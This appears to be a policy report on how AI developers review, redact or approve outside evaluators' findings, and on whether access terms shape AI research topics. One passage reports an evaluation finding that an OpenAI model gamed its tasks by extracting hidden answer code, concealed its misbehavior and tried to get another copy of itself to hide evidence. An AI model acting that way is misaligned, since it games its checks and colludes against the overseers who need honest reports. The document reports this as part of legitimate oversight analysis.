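A researcher who studies a public model through an ordinary account can usually publish her findings without showing them to the developer first. An evaluator who has seen an unreleased model or a company's internal records usually has to let the developer review the findings before publication. In the agreements that companies and evaluators have described publicly, the developer can at least remove confidential facts, and OpenAI has sometimes reserved the right to approve the whole report.

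### From no review to approval

The table lists the rights a developer might hold over someone else's findings, from weakest to strongest.

| Right | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read the findings when everyone else does | METR's 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the companies' involvement |
| Notice of security flaws | Learn about a flaw, but not change or hold back the paper | OpenAI's policy on research publications |
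| Advance sight | Read the findings early and prepare a response | Cohere's grants for AI safety research, with four weeks' notice |
| Removal of confidential facts | Strike out nonpublic information | Anthropic's agreement with METR (2026) |
| Delay | Ask the researcher to publish later | OpenAI's agreements with embedded assessors (2026) |
| Approval | Stop publication | OpenAI's contracts for testing models before release (2025) |

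The order of these rights is approximate. A researcher might prefer a three-month delay to losing the one transcript that proves her point, because a fact the developer removes may never be published. A developer can also hold several of these rights at once.

### Ordinary accounts and credit grants

In its sharing and publication policy, OpenAI does not claim a right to approve research papers. It wants people outside the company to be able to evaluate its products, especially their weaknesses and biases. It asks researchers who find a safety or security problem to submit it "immediately" through its vulnerability disclosure program. If a publication concerns security or misuse, OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". It doesn't define these actions, which could include fixing the flaw or closing the researcher's account.

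A model that misleads customers under pressure arguably has a safety problem, so the student should probably report her results to OpenAI. But the policy sets no waiting period, so she could post her paper the same day.

OpenAI is stricter about social media. Users who post the model's answers there must label them as AI-generated and avoid content "that may offend others". Taken literally, the policy would let the student include an abusive exchange in her paper but not post it to promote the paper. The policy is undated, and its suggested wording for crediting the model still mentions GPT-3, so OpenAI probably wrote much of it several years ago.

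The student can probably also quote her Claude transcripts without asking, but she would need Google's written permission to quote a covered preview. Cohere can use its four weeks to fix a flaw before criminals read about it. It can also use them to prepare a rebuttal, or to change the model so that journalists who try the test find nothing wrong.

Some software companies restrict their ordinary customers much more. Licenses for commercial databases have long forbidden users to publish benchmark results without the seller's consent. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. A similar clause would let an AI developer block many of the papers that compare models, but OpenAI expressly permits benchmarking.

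### Why evaluators accept stricter terms

The clearest review clauses are in evaluators' agreements, because evaluators see things the public doesn't. If OpenAI let our student read the raw reasoning it normally hides, for example, it would want to check her paper before she published any of that text, to keep it from competitors.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of this information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

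Evaluators also have their own rules to prevent leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The system covers information about METR's relationships with AI companies, its funding, and its access to unreleased models.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors. One excerpt allows an assessor to use its work in academic publications if the use is noncommercial, it discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

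Confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs. Under the contract, a model's status on the planned publication date determines whether it counts as unreleased, so an evaluator who waits for the launch can quote outputs that were confidential before it. The evaluator still needs OpenAI's approval, because all three conditions apply together.

Another excerpt defines the assessor's work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission even to show it to readers.

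The terms in the last excerpt are more generous, since most information stops being confidential after two years, though trade secrets stay protected. Researchers may also publish noncommercial results from a publicly available version of the technology without written approval. Two people studying the same released model could therefore have different rights under different contracts.

OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidentiality is easier to judge, since people can usually check whether a fact is already public. Accuracy often involves interpretation. If an evaluator writes that a model deceived its user and the company thinks the model made an honest mistake, the company has the advantage because it can withhold approval.

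### METR's reports on OpenAI models

METR published evaluations of GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists all three as partnerships with the developer. METR accepts no payment for such work, but the companies give it access and free tokens.

OpenAI cites the GPT-5 report as an example of work published after OpenAI reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out on November 19, 2025, the day OpenAI published its contract excerpts.

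METR says at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post". OpenAI had given METR the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model without some of its protections, and information about incidents inside the company. Lawyers have an obvious role in protecting such secrets. The communications team's role is more worrying, since part of its job is to protect the company's reputation.

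METR says it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review was for confidential information and intellectual property, not for conclusions about risk. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone, or to make any other changes it considered problematic. METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that was by then public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on nonpublic information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

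OpenAI approved a METR report that contained many unfavorable findings. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, but considered neither figure reliable. It also reported that the model had concealed misbehavior, and that incidents inside OpenAI included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence.

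This is decent evidence that OpenAI didn't use its power to approve the report to remove embarrassing facts. But METR also concluded that the model wasn't capable of fully automating AI research, and it found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the misbehavior. A report that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model would have been a harder test of the informal understanding.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

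On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require narrow redactions, which *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes as covering "certain sensitive findings". Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

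A company can remove a great deal from a report even without the right to veto its publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

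METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if all the evidence had supported the same conclusion, because other experts might have interpreted it differently but can't see it.

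Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

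METR did publish some details that were awkward for Anthropic. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could presumably have removed these details as nonpublic, but it did not.

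METR also openly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and judged the redactions in the public version "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given (METR, 2025). An evaluator who has seen the redacted text can at least check for readers whether the developer's stated reasons apply to it.

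Other developers have accepted similar arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and decided which nonpublic information it could disclose. METR reported that none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report. The speed of a company's research may be a more sensitive subject, because evidence about it could show competitors how to catch up.

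### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see it in advance and can request redactions of nonpublic information. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

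Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results on such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the complete findings, so OpenAI's managers can't withhold any from it. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions to the committee.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

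Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system missed a serious incident, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can't report the incident. It can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the report but could also exclude a true account from the person who knew most about the problem.

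Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, does its assessments mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do to a report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts for testing before release (2025) | Refuse written approval | In one excerpt, the terms themselves are confidential |
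| Anthropic and METR, assessment of research speed (2026) | Remove any nonpublic information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| OpenAI and Transluce (2026) | Read it early, request redactions and exclude results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) | Request redactions and decline to confirm what employees said | How the redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

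NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the new program falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. Its publication terms, however, are better than the approval clause in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers about the restrictions, and neither describes a general right for OpenAI to reject their conclusions.

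### Publication rights in clinical trials

Drug companies have made similar agreements with academic doctors for much longer. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols, or written plans, of randomized trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Companies were involved in 647 of the trials, and 456 of those trials' protocols mentioned an agreement about publishing the results.

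In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company had the right to disapprove or at least review publications. Only 39 left the academics free of constraints, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers couldn't see. Academics were unconstrained in 14 of the 417 company-sponsored trials, compared with 25 of the 39 sponsored by academic investigators.

The 86% includes trials in which a company had a veto and trials in which it had only a weaker right to comment. Kasenda and colleagues combined the two because the protocols were often ambiguous. They cite an earlier study of 88 Danish protocols, which found that companies could have prevented publication in half of the trials. Neither figure measures how often companies used these rights.

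Kasenda and colleagues also found that 60% of company-sponsored trials led to a full journal article, the same share as for investigator-sponsored trials with some company support. This sample therefore gives no sign that company sponsors suppressed more trials, although the researchers cite other work in which industry-sponsored trials were less likely to be published.

Journal readers rarely learned about the agreements. The protocols for 240 of the published trials gave the company a right of review or disapproval, but 177 of the articles didn't mention it. In 25 articles, the authors suggested they had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contradicted them. METR's note at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report gave readers the information that most of these articles left out.

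Medical editors have a stricter standard than AI evaluators do. An international committee of journal editors advises researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with their ability to analyze, interpret and publish their data. Kasenda and colleagues also quote a recommendation that editors may refuse to consider an article if a sponsor has asserted control over the right to publish. A journal that followed this recommendation could have turned down METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the report was accurate.

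The comparison with drug trials fits evaluators better than ordinary academics. An outsider can't simply pay to repeat a drug trial or an assessment of a company's internal records, but another researcher can often repeat a survey of a public model within a week.

### Secrets, softened findings and unwritten reports

The best argument for review is that companies would show evaluators much less without it. METR wants developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and has called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for secrets that evaluators might disclose by accident. Review can also protect the public by keeping dangerous details out of reports, such as the exact jailbreak prompt an evaluator used to get weapons advice past a safeguard.

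Discussion with the developer can also improve a report, because someone who has worked with an evaluation system for years will often notice mistakes that an outside researcher misses. METR obtained more evidence from Anthropic while reviewing the company's 2025 sabotage report, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions.

A developer can keep trade secrets and dangerous prompts out of a publication with a right to remove confidential facts, and it can suggest corrections that the evaluator doesn't have to accept. Neither requires a right to approve the whole text. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo suggests that OpenAI finds the narrower right acceptable, even when the evaluator sees more of its internal information than an ordinary tester does.

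An approval right can affect a report before anyone at the company reads it, because an evaluator who expects to discuss each sentence with a communications team may choose milder words in the first draft. METR can truthfully report that OpenAI's review didn't change its tone, but nobody can know how METR would have written without the review. Readers can check changes made after the first draft if the evaluator publishes every version. METR (2026) did this for its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, releasing the original and updated reviews with appendices on the differences.

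Reports that were never written are harder to detect. Kasenda and colleagues could count unpublished clinical trials because ethics committees had kept plans written before the results were known. Evaluators of AI models often announce a project only when it is finished, so a project they abandon may leave no public trace. OpenAI's latest agreements are better in this respect because Apollo has said in advance that it will publish two reports, and has described what they will cover, so people will notice if one doesn't appear.

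Even an honest report with fair redactions leaves readers relying on the evaluator's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards because the science is too young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. If experts agreed on the right test, a trusted evaluator could run it in private and announce the result, but experts need to see the evidence while they still disagree about how to interpret it.

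Our student would have less to tell readers about what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic. But she can publish every prompt and answer, and anyone who doubts her conclusions can ask the model the same 40 questions, as long as the company still offers it.

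## Do these conditions change which questions get studied?

They probably do, but nobody has measured how much. The evidence about AI comes mainly from counts of published papers, which leave out the work researchers gave up, and from researchers' own accounts of what they avoid. The effect is clearer in other fields. After X, formerly Twitter, ended free data access for academics in 2023, researchers reported that they had canceled, paused or moved more than 100 projects.

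### How a condition can change a project

Our student wants to hold long conversations in which someone presses a top model to break a promise. The table shows how each condition could turn this project into a different study, and what evidence would reveal the change.

| Condition | What she might do instead | Evidence that would show the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small grants | Ask single questions, or use a cheap model | Researchers with larger grants choose longer tests and better models |
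| Listed topics | Rewrite her proposal to fit the list, or give up after a rejection | Proposals change when the list changes, and rejected applicants drop their projects |
| Forbidden methods | Leave out the pressure, or never train a classifier on the answers | Researchers use a method on open models but rarely on closed models whose terms forbid it |
| Fear of suspension | Test a white lie and avoid anything harsher | Researchers with a promise of protection run riskier tests than similar people without one |
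| Personal contacts | Not apply, because she knows nobody at the company | Reviewers favor the same proposal when they know who wrote it |

The developers hold much of the evidence on this question. OpenAI and Anthropic know which proposals they rejected but don't publish them, so outsiders can't check whether unsuccessful applicants asked different questions from successful ones.

A list of topics especially disadvantages questions that nobody at the company has thought of. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, warns that a developer who selects people by priority area may overlook contributions it didn't foresee. Credits also don't make every listed topic possible to study. On its *Researcher Access Program* page, OpenAI invites applicants to ask how its models work "mechanistically". That research often requires the weights, and the API returns little more than the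 model's answers, so a researcher with that question would do better to download an open model.

Some researchers can still study their topic, but not by the best method. For example, a health chatbot's answers may depend on what the app has stored about the patient, but terms of service and bot detection restrict large-scale tests of the app. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) warns that a study through the API may miss the behavior of interest. The researcher may then publish a sound study of the API that doesn't fully answer her original question.

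### What safety researchers said they avoided

Longpre and colleagues gave the most detailed account of these effects in March 2024, when they summarized informal discussions with others who tested AI models. They reported an incentive to work on less important risks. For example, a researcher might choose a harmless prompt attack over a dangerous one, or test a model's text instead of its images or use of software tools, which would be more provocative. The testers were unsure how the companies and other researchers would react, so the terms may be only part of the explanation.

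Fear could also delay research. Many researchers waited until someone else had published a similar study, then kept their methods within its limits. If this is common, one suspension could affect many people who never lost an account, because they would have no successful example to follow.

Other researchers did the research but hesitated to share it. Without clear guidance on when to tell a company about a flaw or whether to publish the prompts, some showed their findings only to a small group, such as close personal contacts. That makes the work harder to reproduce, and a count of published papers will miss some of the most sensitive results.

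Longpre and colleagues also described a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programs, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. They offered a more innocent explanation as well, that the companies had too many applications and too few people to read them. OpenAI has since promised to email every applicant, which should mean that everyone gets a reply but doesn't show whether connections affect who gets in.

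Researchers also had to choose between open and closed models. They preferred to test systems with millions of users, since flaws in those systems could do harm immediately. But they often needed things that closed systems rarely provide, such as a version from before safety training or a model that wouldn't change during the study. When a closed system refuses a request, an outsider may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the prompt. Someone who wants to understand why models refuse therefore has a reason to study an open one, even if few people use it.

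Longpre and colleagues warned that their sample was skewed because they had talked to people who chose to do safety research, and hadn't heard from people who chose not to, had no access, or stayed away because they feared legal trouble. The people most affected by the terms were therefore the least likely to be included, so the findings could understate the problem. The findings could also overstate it, because the researchers were arguing for a safe harbor and many of their peers probably wanted one too.

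Two later sources repeat these concerns but add little independent evidence. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that researchers outside the elite groups feared losing their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the experiences behind the 2024 paper, says that account restrictions could make people reluctant to investigate certain risks or systems. It also mentions an open letter calling for a safe harbor, with more than 350 signatures, which shows that many people wanted protection but not how many had changed a project.

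### Which models do papers use?

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues believed that most outside testing involved Meta's Llama 2 or OpenAI's models. They thought Llama 2 was popular because researchers could download and attack it without risking their accounts. OpenAI's models were capable, widely used and available through an API.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Llama was the most common model, followed by GPT. They also surveyed 229 first authors about computing resources, but not about terms of service. They found no strong link between the computing power a paper used and its field or method. This is weak evidence against the idea that budgets decide topics, because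 they counted graphics processors, which many API studies don't need.

The pattern has since changed. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched about 21 million articles and identified 157,446 that used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026. The table shows the percentage of papers in 2026 that used each family of models. Papers that used one family often apply a model to some other problem, while papers that used several are more likely to compare models.

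| Model family | Papers that used one family | Papers that used several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba, mostly downloadable) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta, downloadable) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (Google) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek (downloadable) | 3.0% | 26.2% |

Researchers have moved a long way from OpenAI since 2023, when GPT appeared in 80.9% of the papers that used one model family. Its terms don't seem to be the main reason. If they were, downloadable models in general would probably have gained, but Llama and Mistral both lost ground between 2025 and 2026 while Qwen grew. Researchers seem to want a downloadable model only if it is also good and cheap.

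Model choice also varies by country. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that among 2026 papers that used one model family, 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a downloadable Chinese model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Access rules may contribute, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't include China among the countries where they sell their services. But researchers at Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to use downloadable models from outside China, which suggests that language, price or familiarity also played a part. Dunivin says that researchers' motives can't be determined from the data.

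#### Old models and small budgets

Academics do test older or weaker models, as one might expect if budgets limit research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other areas. It used an index that combines many benchmark scores to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test.

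The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores roughly 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index. Most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Academics were behind on either measure, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on the assumed test dates.

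In 4,014 papers, the researchers could have used a better model from the same family, released within about three months of the one they tested. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was available. GPT-3.5 was far cheaper, which fits the budget explanation well.

Cost also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 was still the second most common model in papers published in 2025, just behind GPT-4o, since OpenAI charged more for the original GPT-4 than for its successor. Slow publication or habit is a better explanation for those papers. Gringras and Salahshoor mention both publication delays and the cost of API access as possible causes of the overall gap, but they don't estimate how much each contributed.

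In their own project, they had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers, but switched to a DeepSeek model, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token. The switch didn't change their question because they were using the model as a tool, but a student whose question is about GPT can't make the same switch.

Medical researchers have fallen behind too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf et al., 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family in a study and the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in spring 2026. If researchers had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months. They did move to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up with the companies' releases.

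### Does industry money change the topics?

Researchers rarely disclose enough for anyone to compare papers that used free credits with papers that didn't. Only about 15% of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected gave details of their funding. Studies of industry influence therefore look at broader ties, such as grants, jobs and joint projects.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the topics that companies and universities choose. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and copyright. These subjects appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

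Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' neglect of these subjects partly to commercial incentives. The universities weren't selling chatbots, yet they published almost as little. One likely reason is that outsiders can't see how people use the deployed systems. With an API account, a researcher can ask a model for financial advice but can't see what real customers asked or whether they lost money. If this is the main obstacle, larger credit grants wouldn't remove it. The keyword search may also have missed relevant papers that used other words.

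Strauss and colleagues found that only academics now study ethics and bias, so dependence on AI companies' models hasn't made academics copy the companies' research agenda.

The best evidence of a tilt in topics comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in papers on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

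The companies may have persuaded researchers to change topics, or they may have supported researchers who already preferred topics that suited the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell which. The second would be enough to change a field, because researchers with convenient questions would get more help even if nobody abandoned a question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also added up each author's years of funding or collaboration with each company, and found that the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total.

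In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) found that the share of papers at ten AI conferences that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. This study is less informative here because its data end before ChatGPT had much effect on research, and because they mostly measured who cited whom.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that evaluation on companies' terms also encourages a narrow view of what evaluation is for, centered on the developer. An evaluator might ask whether a model is ready for release but never ask whether anyone outside the company wanted it. This is an argument about how the field might develop, and testing it would take years of data.

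### Seeds and tweets

Insect scientists had a similar dispute with seed companies. Pollack reported in *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research* that 26 specialists in corn insects had complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency in February 2009. Anyone who bought genetically modified seed had to sign an agreement that prohibited research without the company's approval. The scientists wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions", including how well the crops performed and how insects might become resistant to them. The signers withheld their names because nearly all needed the industry's cooperation.

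One entomologist, Ken Ostlie, spoke publicly, telling The New York Times that a study of corn and rootworms had to stop after the seed company Syngenta withdrew its permission. The link between the license and the lost study is clear in his case, but such links are seldom clear for AI. By May 2010, companies such as Monsanto had made some concessions, though researchers still complained of resistance, according to Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010).

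The seed agreements were much stricter than the AI companies' terms. OpenAI expressly permits benchmarking, and our student can ask Claude about its values without anyone's approval. Anthropic's rule against training a model on Claude's outputs without authorization is closer to the seed license, because it restricts a whole method regardless of the purpose of the research.

The change at X is useful evidence because it was sudden. Academics could previously collect data on about 10 million posts a month for free. In February 2023 the company told them this would end, and the cheapest replacement cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts, a thousandth as many. Researchers' interests presumably didn't change as suddenly, so the new conditions are the obvious explanation for most of what followed.

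That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers for Reuters, as Dang reported there. Mezha (2023) gives the breakdown.

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Researchers canceled the project | 30 |
| The project slowed or stalled | 47 |
| Researchers moved to another platform | 27 |
| The project continued, in some cases with less new data | 47 |

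The researchers who moved away from X mostly planned to study Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with one of the people behind the survey. They kept their careers and perhaps their methods, but they were no longer learning about X. Similarly, a researcher who gives up on Claude and tests Qwen instead is no longer learning about Claude.

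About half of the respondents also worried about legal action. In July, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that reported on hate speech on the platform. The survey can't fully separate the effect of this fear from the effect of the price. It also probably attracted people with a grievance, so although it shows that the new conditions stopped dozens of projects, it doesn't show what share of all research on X they affected.

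The comparison exaggerates the likely effect of AI companies' terms on small studies, because academics can often afford to run these at the ordinary price. It fits better when a developer withdraws a model or setting that a project depends on, as OpenAI did with Codex.

### The case that the conditions matter little

OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that their programs have mostly added research. A student with no budget who gets $1,000 can run a study that wouldn't otherwise exist, even if it is smaller than she wanted.

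A shift in published topics doesn't prove that credits displaced other work. Suppose researchers with their own money carry out 100 studies in a year, 20 of them on dangerous behavior. If credits then pay for another 30 studies, all on milder topics, the share on dangerous behavior falls from 20% to about 15%, even though all 20 of those studies still happen. Credits displace work only if they attract researchers who would otherwise have studied something riskier.

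OpenAI's list also includes some topics that could produce bad news for the company, such as misuse and red teaming, so avoiding bad news is probably not its main aim.

Researchers who don't get credits can buy access, and many have used methods that the terms forbid. By March 2024, outside researchers had published jailbreaks based on persuasion, less common languages and automatically generated prompts. Some had shown that customers could remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Longpre and colleagues argue that the terms discourage such work, but they cite many of these papers themselves, so evidently many researchers were not deterred.

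Researchers can also avoid the terms by using open models, which may be better for some purposes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models, because outsiders know too little about them. It also points out that hosting companies now run open models cheaply, so researchers don't need their own hardware. If the paper is right, terms that drive academics to open models may sometimes improve their work.

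These are good reasons to doubt that the terms have greatly reduced the total amount of research, but they are less convincing when applied to particular questions. A professor with a large grant still has to follow the usage policy, and our student can't test Qwen to find out whether Claude keeps its promises. The published jailbreaks came from people who took the risk, so we can learn little from them about anyone who decided against it. The conditions probably matter most for studies that need a specific closed model and either a forbidden method or data that only the developer has.

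### A study that could separate the causes

To find out how much the terms matter, someone would have to record what researchers wanted to study before the conditions affected them. Suppose a foundation recruits 400 researchers, including some who have never tested a closed model. Each describes and ranks the three studies she would most like to run on one developer's model if money and permission were no problem. The foundation then randomly assigns each researcher to one of four groups.

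| | Ordinary terms | Written permission for the methods she needs, and a promise not to suspend her account |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in credits | 100 researchers | 100 researchers |
| $10,000 in credits | 100 researchers | 100 researchers |

All the researchers are free to choose any topic. A year later, judges who don't know which group each researcher was in compare her work with her original list. They note whether she ran her first choice, how long her conversations were, and how harmful the behavior she tested for was.

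Comparing the two rows would show the effect of money, and comparing the two columns would show the effect of the terms. Fashion would influence researchers in every group, but random assignment should spread its effects about evenly, so fashion is unlikely to explain a large difference.

If 40% of researchers under ordinary terms ran their first-choice project and 55% of those with protection did, a study of this size would detect the difference about 86% of the time. It would usually miss a difference of five percentage points. Protection might also matter more to people with larger grants, but the foundation would need about four times as many participants to measure that as precisely. The credits alone would cost up to $2.2 million at list prices.

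The foundation could test the influence of personal contacts and listed topics more cheaply. Reviewers would score the same proposals with and without the applicants' names, and only half the applicants would see a list of topics before writing.

The main experiment requires permission that only a developer can grant. The experiment would probably exclude weapons research, so the results wouldn't cover the most dangerous questions. Some participants might also be so used to the existing rules that they would leave forbidden methods off their original lists, which would make the terms look less important than they are.

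Researchers could study this without a developer's help by counting papers before and after a rule changes. Suppose a developer starts to require permission for a method, and the number of papers that use it on the developer's model falls from 60 a year to 45. Over the same period, papers that use it on open models rise from 200 to 220. If papers on the developer's model had also increased by 10%, there would have been 66, which is 21 more than the actual number.

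A price rise could have caused the same shortfall. To check, the researchers would also count papers that use permitted methods of similar cost on the same closed model. If that count holds steady, price probably didn't cause the shortfall, and the new rule is a more likely explanation. They would have to wait a year or two for enough papers to appear.

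## How independent is a researcher whose access the developer can end?

Our student can ask Claude about its values, decide what the answers mean and publish her paper without showing it to Anthropic, but she can't continue her research on Claude if Anthropic closes her account. An evaluator who works inside the company sees far more than she does, but needs the company's cooperation at almost every step.

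This section divides independence into six powers: choosing the question, choosing the method, checking the data, interpreting the result, publishing it, and continuing the work afterward. The table scores three kinds of researcher on each. "High" means that the researcher decides alone, "medium" that she decides within the developer's limits, and "low" that the developer decides. The scores are rough judgments about the usual terms at OpenAI and Anthropic, and individual contracts differ.

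| Power | Ordinary paying user | Credit holder | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
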